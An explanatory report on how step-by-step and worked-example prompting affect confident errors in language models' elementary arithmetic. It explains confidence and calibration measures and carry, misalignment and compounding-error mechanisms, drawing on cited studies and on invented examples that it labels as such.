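# Why step-by-step and worked-example prompting reduce but do not remove confident errors in language models' elementary arithmetic

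## Confidence, calibration and confident errors

Large language models sometimes make mistakes in elementary arithmetic, and they often give wrong answers with as much confidence as right ones. Users can usually reduce the number of mistakes by asking the model to write out its working step by step, or by showing it a few solved problems first. The remaining mistakes can still look certain, sometimes more certain than the ones these methods prevent.

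Whether that counts as an improvement depends on what "confidence" means. Researchers use the word for at least three quantities, and one can be high while another is low for the same answer. They also evaluate these quantities with measures that differ in what earns a good score.

### How a model arrives at an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The model actually works with tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. To answer a question, it reads the prompt (the user's text), computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that ends the response.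 Unless developers connect the model to a calculator, it produces the digits of a sum in the same way as the words around them.

When choosing each token, a program can always take the most probable one, so that the same prompt gives the same text every time. More often it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the most probable word has a probability of 0.44 at the normal setting, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. Because the draw is random, a model can answer a subtraction problem with 897 now and answer the same problem with 907 a minute later.

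Developers first train a network only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model. This model answers a question where a base model might add another question. To produce reasoning models, developers train further on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. This training rewards correct results, and the model learns to write out long workings in which it checks and revises earlier steps.

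Working of this kind, written before the final answer, is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with two versions of one prompt. Both begin with a solved problem about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. They then ask how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. In the first version, the solution to the tennis-ball problem is just the answer, 11, and the model wrongly answered 27 to the apple problem. In the second version, the solution includes the steps (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). The model then wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

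Both versions are worked-example prompts, also called few-shot prompts, but only the second demonstrates a chain of thought. A user can also ask for steps without showing any example, and current reasoning models write steps by default. Worked examples do not change the network. According to Jurafsky and Martin, they seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer, and even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

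Tests of elementary arithmetic are of two different kinds, one of which consists of bare sums and products. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." with random numbers of 1 to 100 digits and 100 problems for each length. Such tests go back to the first large models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported 100% accuracy on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition when the prompt included solved sums.

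The other kind is the school word problem. The best-known collection is GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It holds about 8,500 problems that take between two and eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, who get 6 each. A model can misread the story and give a wrong answer even though its arithmetic is correct, so a result about confidence on GSM8K cannot be applied to bare sums without further argument. Cobbe and colleagues also estimated that just under 2% of the problems contain serious mistakes. Once models solve nearly all the rest, some of their apparent confident errors may be faults in the problem or the answer key.

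### Three kinds of confidence

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses the subtraction 952 − 55 = 897 as an illustration. Its CalibratedMath test began the study of stated confidence on arithmetic. This section uses the same subtraction as an example, but the numbers attached to it are invented.

A model's **stated confidence** is the probability or phrase of certainty that it writes about its own answer, such as "Confidence: 95%" after the answer 897. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models choose among ten bands that ran from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The model generates the "95" token by token, just as it generates the answer, and nothing in that process forces the number to match any probability inside the network.

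**Token confidence** reads those inner probabilities directly. Say the model writes one digit per token and gives 0.97 to the 8, then 0.90 to the 9 and 0.94 to the 7, each time taking account of the digits already written. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

$$0.97 \times 0.90 \times 0.94 \approx 0.82$$

Longer answers multiply more token probabilities and so get lower products, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. The cube root of 0.82 is 0.94, so the same three probabilities yield a confidence of 82% or 94%, depending on the convention. The division into tokens also matters. Bie and colleagues note that GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so 897 would be a single token with a single probability. Lin and colleagues point out that token probabilities apply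 to a particular string of text, and a model may spread its probability over "897" and "The answer is 897" although both make the same claim. In arithmetic, a prompt that asks for the number alone keeps this problem small.

**Agreement confidence** is the share of responses that give the most common answer when a model is asked the same question several times with random sampling. Suppose ten runs produce the correct answer, 897, seven times, and 907 twice and 997 once, with each wrong answer coming from a forgotten borrow. Agreement is then 70%. The measure doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but it requires ten runs instead of one. It also depends on the temperature, because if the model always chose the most probable token, all ten runs would agree whether or not the answer was right.

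So the same correct answer has a confidence of 95%, 82% or 70%, depending on the measure. Researchers have not settled which of the three best separates right answers from wrong ones. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that ranked the measures in different orders, and shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. For example, in a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which put 50 hard science questions to GPT-4.1 mini, agreement had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, either difference could be due to chance. A claim that a prompt makes a model "more confident" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure.

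### Calibration, and four ways to score it

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. Of all the answers to which a model gives 80%, four in five should be right. In symbols, for every level of confidence p,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Models' stated confidence often exceeds their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct. This 9-point difference is a simple measure of overconfidence. The difference varied considerably between tests, with most of the models overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on two of the easier ones.

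Three other measures recur throughout the research on this subject. The following ten answers, again invented, show what each of them picks up.

| Problem | Model's answer | Correct? | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 + 37 | 85 | yes | 95% |
| 63 − 28 | 35 | yes | 95% |
| 7 × 8 | 56 | yes | 95% |
| 952 − 55 | 897 | yes | 95% |
| 604 − 187 | 427 | no (417) | 95% |
| 125 + 268 | 393 | yes | 80% |
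| 34 × 6 | 204 | yes | 80% |
| 487 + 396 | 873 | no (883) | 80% |
| 23 × 17 | 391 | yes | 60% |
| 86 × 47 | 4,032 | no (4,042) | 60% |

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\bigr|$$

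Here N is the number of answers and n_g is the number in group g. In the table, the five answers at 95% confidence have an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.15. The three at 80% have an accuracy of 67%, a gap of 0.13, and the two at 60% have an accuracy of 50%, a gap of 0.10. Weighted by group size, the gaps add up to 0.075 + 0.040 + 0.020 = 0.135. Real studies usually divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Since the formula ignores the sign of each gap, an underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.135.

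The **Brier score** needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence c and the outcome z, where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A correct answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, while the wrong answer at 95% adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The ten terms add up to 2.1525, giving a Brier score of 0.215, and that wrong answer accounts for more than two fifths of it. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

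**AUROC** ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") asks only about order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Seven correct and three wrong answers form 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 10 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 4, and the two tie in 7. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (10 + 3.5) / 21 = 0.64, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. It depends only on how the confidence values are ordered, not on how high they are. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example in which two correct answers have confidences of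 0.9 and 0.5 and a wrong one has 0.1, for an AUROC of 1. If the three values were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the AUROC would still be 1, even though the model would be assigning 97% confidence to a wrong answer.

The opposite failure, in which confidence matches average accuracy but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, matters more for arithmetic. Suppose a model attaches 95% confidence to every answer and gets 940 of 1,000 easy sums right. All its answers fall into one group, so its ECE is |0.94 − 0.95| = 0.01, and its Brier score is 0.057. Both scores look good, but the 60 wrong answers carry the same 95% as the 940 right ones. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, which means that using the model's confidence to find the mistakes is no better than random guessing. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can be deceptively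 low on tests with high accuracy, and *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC beside ECE for this reason.

Real models come fairly close to this caricature. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, right or wrong, when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave confidence levels in the bands around 85% and 95% for more than 80% of its answers to trivia questions.

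The same arithmetic sets a trap for anyone who compares prompts. If every answer has confidence q and a share a of the answers is right, then, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026),

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

If a prompt raises accuracy from 60% to 90% while the model still states 95% confidence in every answer, expected calibration error (ECE) drops from 0.35 to 0.05 only because the model makes fewer mistakes. Yang and colleagues found this effect in practice, with a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and ECE across 40 comparisons of paired models. One of their controls was to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. With controls of this sort, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be the worse calibrated one. A lower ECE after step-by-step prompting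 is therefore weak evidence that the remaining errors have become easier to spot.

### The two factors in a confident error

A confident error is a wrong answer whose confidence reaches some chosen threshold, say 90%. Researchers in other fields already count such errors. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, define an "Unsafe Confident Error Rate" for medical questions, and *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) has a "High-Confidence Error Rate" for legal cases, with a threshold of 9 out of 10. On the legal test the rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Both definitions divide by all answers, not by the wrong ones alone, and the choice of divisor is important, because the rate over all answers is a product:

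$$P(\text{wrong and confident}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{confident} \mid \text{wrong})$$

A prompt can raise one of the two factors while lowering the other. In an invented example, a model answers the same 1,000 questions twice, once directly and once step by step.

| Invented example, 1,000 questions | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong answers with high confidence | 240 | 90 |
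| Share of all answers that are wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Share of wrong answers that are confident | 60% | 90% |
| Confident errors as a share of all answers | 24% | 9% |

Confident errors fall from 240 to 90, but their share of all errors rises from 60% to 90%. A teacher who rechecked every low-confidence answer would catch 160 of the 400 mistakes in the direct answers, but only 10 of the 100 in the step-by-step ones. Prompting can therefore reduce confident errors without removing them, because it lowers the total number of errors but may leave the confident share unchanged or increase it.

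Step-by-step prompting does not guarantee fewer confident errors either. If it had cut the wrong answers only to 300, with the same 90% of them confident, there would have been 270 confident errors, up from 240. But confident errors cannot outnumber all errors, so their number must fall once the prompt brings the total number of wrong answers below 240, even if the model is confident in every one.

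The share of errors that are confident differs from the share of confident answers that are wrong, and one can rise while the other falls. To extend the invented example, suppose the model was confident on 480 of its 600 correct direct answers and on 855 of its 900 correct step-by-step answers. Of 720 confident direct answers, 240 are wrong, or one in three. Of 945 confident step-by-step answers, 90 are wrong, or fewer than one in ten. A reader therefore has much better reason to believe a confident answer after step-by-step working. But the same prompt can improve calibration while making confidence less useful for detecting errors. AUROC, computed on high against low confidence, falls from 0.60 to 0.53 because the model is now highly confident in nearly all its answers, including the wrong ones.

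A similar pattern appears in real data when confidence is measured by agreement among repeated answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on five problem sets, using the same weights with reasoning mode on and off, and drew eight answers to each problem. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. But the remaining wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons of model and problem set. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The harder mix of problems left after reasoning does not fully explain this increase, which also appeared in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems on which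 each mode gave at least two wrong answers. Because the problems were harder than school arithmetic and Althoubi measured matching among wrong answers, not stated confidence, a similar pattern in simple sums remains an inference.

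## How arithmetic errors arise and what prompting does to their number

People add long numbers from right to left, because each column may pass a carry to the column on its left. A language model writes the answer from left to right, so it writes the leading digit before any of the digits that decide the carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, but the answer, 402, starts with 4 because the units make 12 and pass a 1 to the tens, which then make 10 and pass a 1 to the hundreds. A model that answers directly has to work out these carries inside the network while it produces the first token.

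### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that smaller models take a shortcut. When such a model writes a digit, it takes account of the column immediately to the right and ignores everything beyond it. Let t be the sum of the two digits in that next column. A carry from further right could add 0 or 1 to t, so the carry c into the current column is one of two values, where the brackets mean rounding down:

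$$c \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

For 147 + 293, the tens digits add to t = 4 + 9 = 13. The carry into the hundreds is 1 whether or not the ones digits carry, so the shortcut gives the correct first digit, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 (the sum is 440). For 147 + 255, t is 4 + 5 = 9, and the carry could be 0 or 1. The shortcut does not determine which, and the account assumes that the model picks one at random, so half of such sums would start with the wrong digit. When a model adds two numbers, this ambiguity arises only if t is 9.

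To test the idea, Baeumel and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models of about 7 billion parameters, 100 three-digit sums for each possible pattern of carries. Both models wrote the first digit correctly at least 99% of the time when one column of lookahead was enough. When the middle digits added up to 9, accuracy on the first digit fell to 77% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma if a carry arrived from the units, and to 71% and 86% if none did. A third model, Llama-3-8B, did not have this problem with three-digit sums, because it writes three digits as a single token. But on six-digit sums, which take two tokens, its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry had to travel two columns to reach the first token.

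The account predicts where errors occur better than it predicts how many there will be. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the shortcut should give the right first digit in 97.4% of sums, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and a little above the 94.6% for Mistral. That calculation treats the 19 possible values of t, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. But 9 is the most common sum of two random digits, occurring in 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so a model that guessed whenever t was 9 would get only 95% right. Both models also did clearly better than a coin toss on the difficult patterns.

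*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a possible explanation for this. It treats the incoming carry as a continuous quantity inside the network that the model in effect rounds down. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, the quantity is (47 + 55)/100 = 1.02, which rounds down to 1. For 147 + 251, it is 0.98, which rounds down to 0. A little noise in the network can push either value across the boundary and make the digit wrong by one. In the study's data, off-by-one errors rose steeply when the quantity was near a whole number. If the middle digits add to 9, the quantity always lies between 0.90 and 1.08, so both accounts predict errors in the same sums, but the noise account does not require a blind guess.

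Adding more numbers makes the problem worse, because the carry can take more values. With four three-digit numbers the carry can reach 3, and the share of completely correct answers in Baeumel and colleagues' tests fell to 38% for Gemma, 42% for Mistral and 60% for Llama-3. They did not test subtraction or larger models, which may look further ahead.

### Products that start right and end wrong

Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that models multiplying two numbers had more success with the first digit of the product than with the last. They ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off and recorded how much probability the correct digit received, which is a form of token confidence. The result is strange because the last digit is easy to find. It depends only on the last digits of the two numbers,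 while the first digit can depend on the whole calculation.

Gambardella and colleagues tested language models on problems such as 592 × 392 = 232,064. Two versions of Llama 2 confidently gave the first digit as 2, but produced the final 4 in only about 20% of samples, although finding it only requires multiplying 2 × 2. They often stopped one digit short. Across ten products of two five-digit numbers, Mistral-7B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.99 and the correct last digit 0.22. The researchers suspect that the models round the numbers internally. Rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the right first digit but doesn't help determine the last one.

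More recent small models make similar errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested five models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters in *Close enough?* (October 2026), using 16,991 multiplication problems that ranged from single digits to three digits by four. Accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama-3.2-3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, and fell as the number of carries rose. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so a reader checking them with a rough estimate would not notice the errors.

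Bolton and colleagues also found that the noise account of addition fit these products worse than a flat line did. In the tens column, 93% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, about twice the rate expected by chance. Models from other families did not show this pattern. Arithmetic errors therefore have no single mechanism, and an explanation that works for sums may fail for products.

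### What goes wrong in very long sums

Large commercial models rarely fail on three-digit sums, so researchers have to look for errors in longer ones. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google gave their 10,000 answer-only sums, of up to 100 digits, to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 can still do hidden working before they reply to an answer-only prompt. The researchers marked leniently, counting a response as correct if any number in it matched the sum.

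The accuracy of every model working without code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Most of the wrong answers came from two kinds of mistake.

A **close carry error** happens when a column, including any carry into it, adds up to 9 and the model carries a 1 anyway, or when it adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. For example, an answer to 147 + 255 that starts with 3 has this error, because the tens column adds up to 10 with the 1 carried from the ones column. Bie and colleagues classified each answer by its leftmost wrong digit.

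A **misalignment error** happens when the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number is shifted one place to the left, the model in effect adds 5,555,550 and 123,456, which gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time, so chance cannot explain the result.

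Together the two kinds made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The share was between 56% and 78% for the remaining models. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 erred mostly by misaligning the numbers. Misalignment is usually easier to spot when checking answers, because it tends to change many digits of the sum, while a close carry error may change only one or two digits out of 50.

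Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often misaligned numbers by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read each digit separately, usually misaligned them by one place but made more misalignment errors overall. Grouping may therefore help, though uneven groups may undo some of the benefit. The evidence is a correlation across a few models that also differ in many other ways.

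Running code removed most but not all of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition, but it still gave wrong answers when it skipped the program or miscopied the result. Bie and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their study explains where the errors come from but does not show whether they sound confident.

Tests published later in 2026 show that the limits are changing quickly. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, April 2026) measures the difficulty of a multiplication by its "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of those digits that are not zero. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, and multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros has a load of 64. Accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Grok 4.20. The paper's fitted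 curve for GPT-5.4 implies an accuracy of more than 99% when multiplying two three-digit numbers, about 68% for two four-digit numbers and less than 1% for two five-digit numbers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began making them only at about 360, on products such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models. In July, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reported 98.5% for GPT-5.5 and 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash on four-digit products, with ten solved examples in the prompt and no visible working. GPT-5.5's interface does not let researchers set the start of its reply, which could bias its score somewhat. Newer models have come out since, so these results probably understate what the best systems can now do.

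### What written steps change

A chain of thought lets the model add digits from right to left. For 147 + 255, it can write 7 + 5 = 12, then 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and then copy out 402. Each carry is already in the text when the model needs it, and no token requires more than a small sum. Writing more tokens also gives the model more computation, because the network runs once for each token.

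In the best-known evidence for this approach, from 2022, Wei and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, eight solved word problems followed by a problem from GSM8K. PaLM solved 18% of the GSM8K problems when the examples gave only answers and 57% when they showed steps. The gain depended on difficulty, and on problems that needed only one operation, showing steps improved the results very little or made them slightly worse. It also did little for models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. Current models with about 10 billion parameters write usable ones.

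Wei and colleagues then tested which part of the chain of thought improved accuracy. They had models write a row of dots as long as the required equation, to provide extra tokens without content, and accuracy did not improve. Putting the working after the answer did not help either, so an explanation added to a finished answer does not make it more accurate, even if it looks just like a chain of thought.

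The result with dots no longer holds for every model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that, in July 2026 tests, filler such as counting upwards raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 51.0% to 61.7% on one arithmetic task and GPT-5.5's from 98.5% to 100% on four-digit products. Some newer models can evidently use the extra tokens to calculate without writing the calculation down.

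A Japanese study from March 2026, Omasa, Goto and Ninomiya's *大規模言語モデルにおける多段階推論による数値計算の評価と改善*, tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, asking for short numerical steps before the answer. Every model added single digits perfectly. On four-digit sums, Qwen2.5-7B got 98% right, but Llama-3.1-8B got only 37%. Multiplication was much harder, and the best model on four-digit products, GLM-Z1-9B, got 68%. These results show that asking for steps does not make a small model reliable, but because every prompt asked for steps, the study does not measure how much the steps improved accuracy over direct answers.

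The errors that remain are mostly slips within a sound procedure or mistakes in choosing the procedure. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of reasoning that had led an older Google model, LaMDA, to wrong answers on GSM8K word problems. In 46%, the reasoning was almost right, apart from something like a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% contained serious errors of understanding or logic. Bare arithmetic has no story to misunderstand, so slips should make up a larger share of the errors there.

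*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B had to multiply 62 by 79 using standard long multiplication. The model correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but then added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. The steps had reduced the multiplication to an easier problem, an addition with no carries, but the model still got it wrong.

### What worked examples add

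A solved problem in the prompt can help even if it shows no working. When Baeumel and colleagues put a single solved sum, such as 359 + 276 = 635, before each new one, Mistral-7B's error rate on three-digit sums fell from 6.6% to 3.5%, and Gemma-7B's from 3.5% to 2.0%.

Most current experiments add worked solutions to a prompt that already asks for steps. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, a paper mainly about training models with rewards based on confidence, report such a comparison on GSM8K:

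| Model | Steps, no examples | Steps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.1% | 90.0% |

Taken at face value, the table shows that examples remove about two fifths of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and nearly two thirds of Qwen2.5-7B's, but almost none of Qwen3-4B's. However, the figure for Qwen3-8B without examples looks odd, because it is much worse than the figure for Qwen3-4B, a model from the same family with half as many parameters.

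*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring fault that could produce such a pattern. Common evaluation programs take the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, a model often puts its answer in a marked box and then keeps writing, so the program may pick up another number and mark a correct response wrong. Examples teach the model to finish with the answer, which raises the score without improving the arithmetic. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, examples no longer helped recent strong models, and most ways of choosing examples scored the same as or slightly below a prompt without any.

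Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both studies tested. Without examples, it got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems wrong in Cheng and colleagues' tests, an accuracy of 86%, while Wang and Zhang report 62.9%. The studies used different prompts and may have extracted answers differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that scoring caused the gap. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether the gains in the table reflect better arithmetic.

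Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples in the prompt and 182 with eight examples. It got 91 problems wrong both times. With the examples, it correctly answered 92 problems it had previously got wrong, but got 91 wrong that it had previously solved. Adding examples can therefore change which problems a model gets wrong even when the total number of errors barely changes.

Examples still helped weaker or older models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, after the scoring was corrected. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many written solutions in training that a few more in the prompt add nothing. As support, they report that the accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5 models hardly changed when they replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX".

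Detailed examples can greatly raise or lower accuracy on bare arithmetic. In Omasa and colleagues' study, examples that spelled out each digit operation raised GLM-Z1-9B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 68.1% to 89.9%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on four-digit division from 56.6% to 0%. More frequent random errors would still leave some answers correct, so a score of zero suggests a systematic failure, perhaps because the model could not reproduce the procedure or number format. The same model reached 91.5% after further training on written long division, which shows that it could learn the method.

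### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable step will sometimes fail, and a longer calculation gives it more opportunities. If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure spoils the answer, then a calculation of n steps succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n$$

Bie and colleagues trace this model to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. To find the length at which half of all answers are wrong, set the probability to one half and take logarithms:

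$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.693}{p}$$

With p = 0.01 this gives about 69 steps, and with p = 0.001 about 693.

| Steps | Correct answers, p = 0.01 | Correct answers, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 693 | 0.1% | 50% |

The chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps, n, but the decline is slow at first if the chance of an error at each step, p, is small. In a short calculation, the share of wrong answers is roughly n × p, so doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the errors. Cutting p to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps at the same accuracy. But the share of wrong answers never reaches zero as long as p is above zero. With p = 0.001, about ten of every 1,000 ten-step problems will still have wrong answers.

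The formula can also estimate how much a better prompt reduces errors at each step. If a four-digit product takes about 30 written steps, GLM-Z1's improvement from 68.1% to 89.9% would correspond to a drop in p from about 1.3% to 0.35%. The examples would have cut the error rate per step by almost three quarters and removed two thirds of the wrong answers, but one product in ten would still be wrong.

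### Where the formula holds and where it fails

Bie and colleagues tested the formula on sums, typically about 75 digits long, that each contained exactly 15 close carries. If a model is equally likely to fail at every close carry, the number it gets right before its first failure should follow a geometric distribution. The results fit this distribution well for several models and best for Gemma 3 27B. Some models made fewer errors than predicted on the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the sum, where fewer digits remain that could affect the carry.

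Omasa and colleagues' results on multiplication allow a harder test. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so it takes 4 such operations for a pair of two-digit numbers and 16 for a pair of four-digit numbers. If p stayed the same, accuracy on the four-digit problems would be the fourth power of accuracy on the two-digit problems. The table compares that prediction with the measured results.

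| Model | Two digits, measured | Four digits, predicted | Four digits, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 97.7% | 91% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.5% | 59% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 95% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 96.2% | 86% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 76% | 4.5% |
| MetaMath-7B | 50.6% | 7% | 0.1% |

All six models did worse than predicted, most by a wide margin, probably because their steps got larger as the problems did. The prompt called for short reasoning, so a model could write the result of 4,924 × 3 in one step, which is harder than multiplying two single digits. A chain of thought keeps p low only if the model breaks the work into small pieces. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, came closest in relative terms, with about three quarters of the predicted accuracy.

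The formula also assumes that all problems are equally risky, which is wrong at least for word problems. In Cheng and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 with them. The two sets had 91 problems in common, but would have shared only about 25 if the errors had fallen at random. Some problems are harder for the model, and a few GSM8K problems have faulty answer keys that no prompt can fix. Such differences make accuracy fall more slowly as the number of steps grows. If half of all problems carried no risk and the other half had p = 0.02 per step, 62% of answers would be correct at 69 steps, instead of 50%, and accuracy would never fall below one half.

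The formula needs p only for steps whose predecessors were all correct. Critics often point out that mistakes lead to further mistakes, but these later mistakes do not affect the count of wrong answers, because the answer is already wrong after the first one. Omasa and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, after training on long division, divided 8,769 by 8,845. It computed 9 × 8,845 as 79,505 instead of 79,605, which made the next remainder 100 too large and the later digits wrong. The model answered 0.99265 instead of 0.99140.

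When one error causes another, p is harder to measure. Gambardella and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's average probability for the correct last digit of a five-digit product rose from 0.22 to 0.55 when they supplied all the earlier digits correctly, although the last digit does not depend on them mathematically. So some errors at the end of a number result from errors at its start. Estimating p from the average accuracy of all digits counts these as separate failures and overestimates the risk of a first mistake.

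Self-correction challenges the formula more seriously because a calculation can recover from a mistake. If the model finds and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the effective failure rate per step falls from p to p(1 − r). With p = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the halfway point moves from 69 steps to 693. But if checking also spoils one correct step in 1,000, the halfway point drops to about 348.

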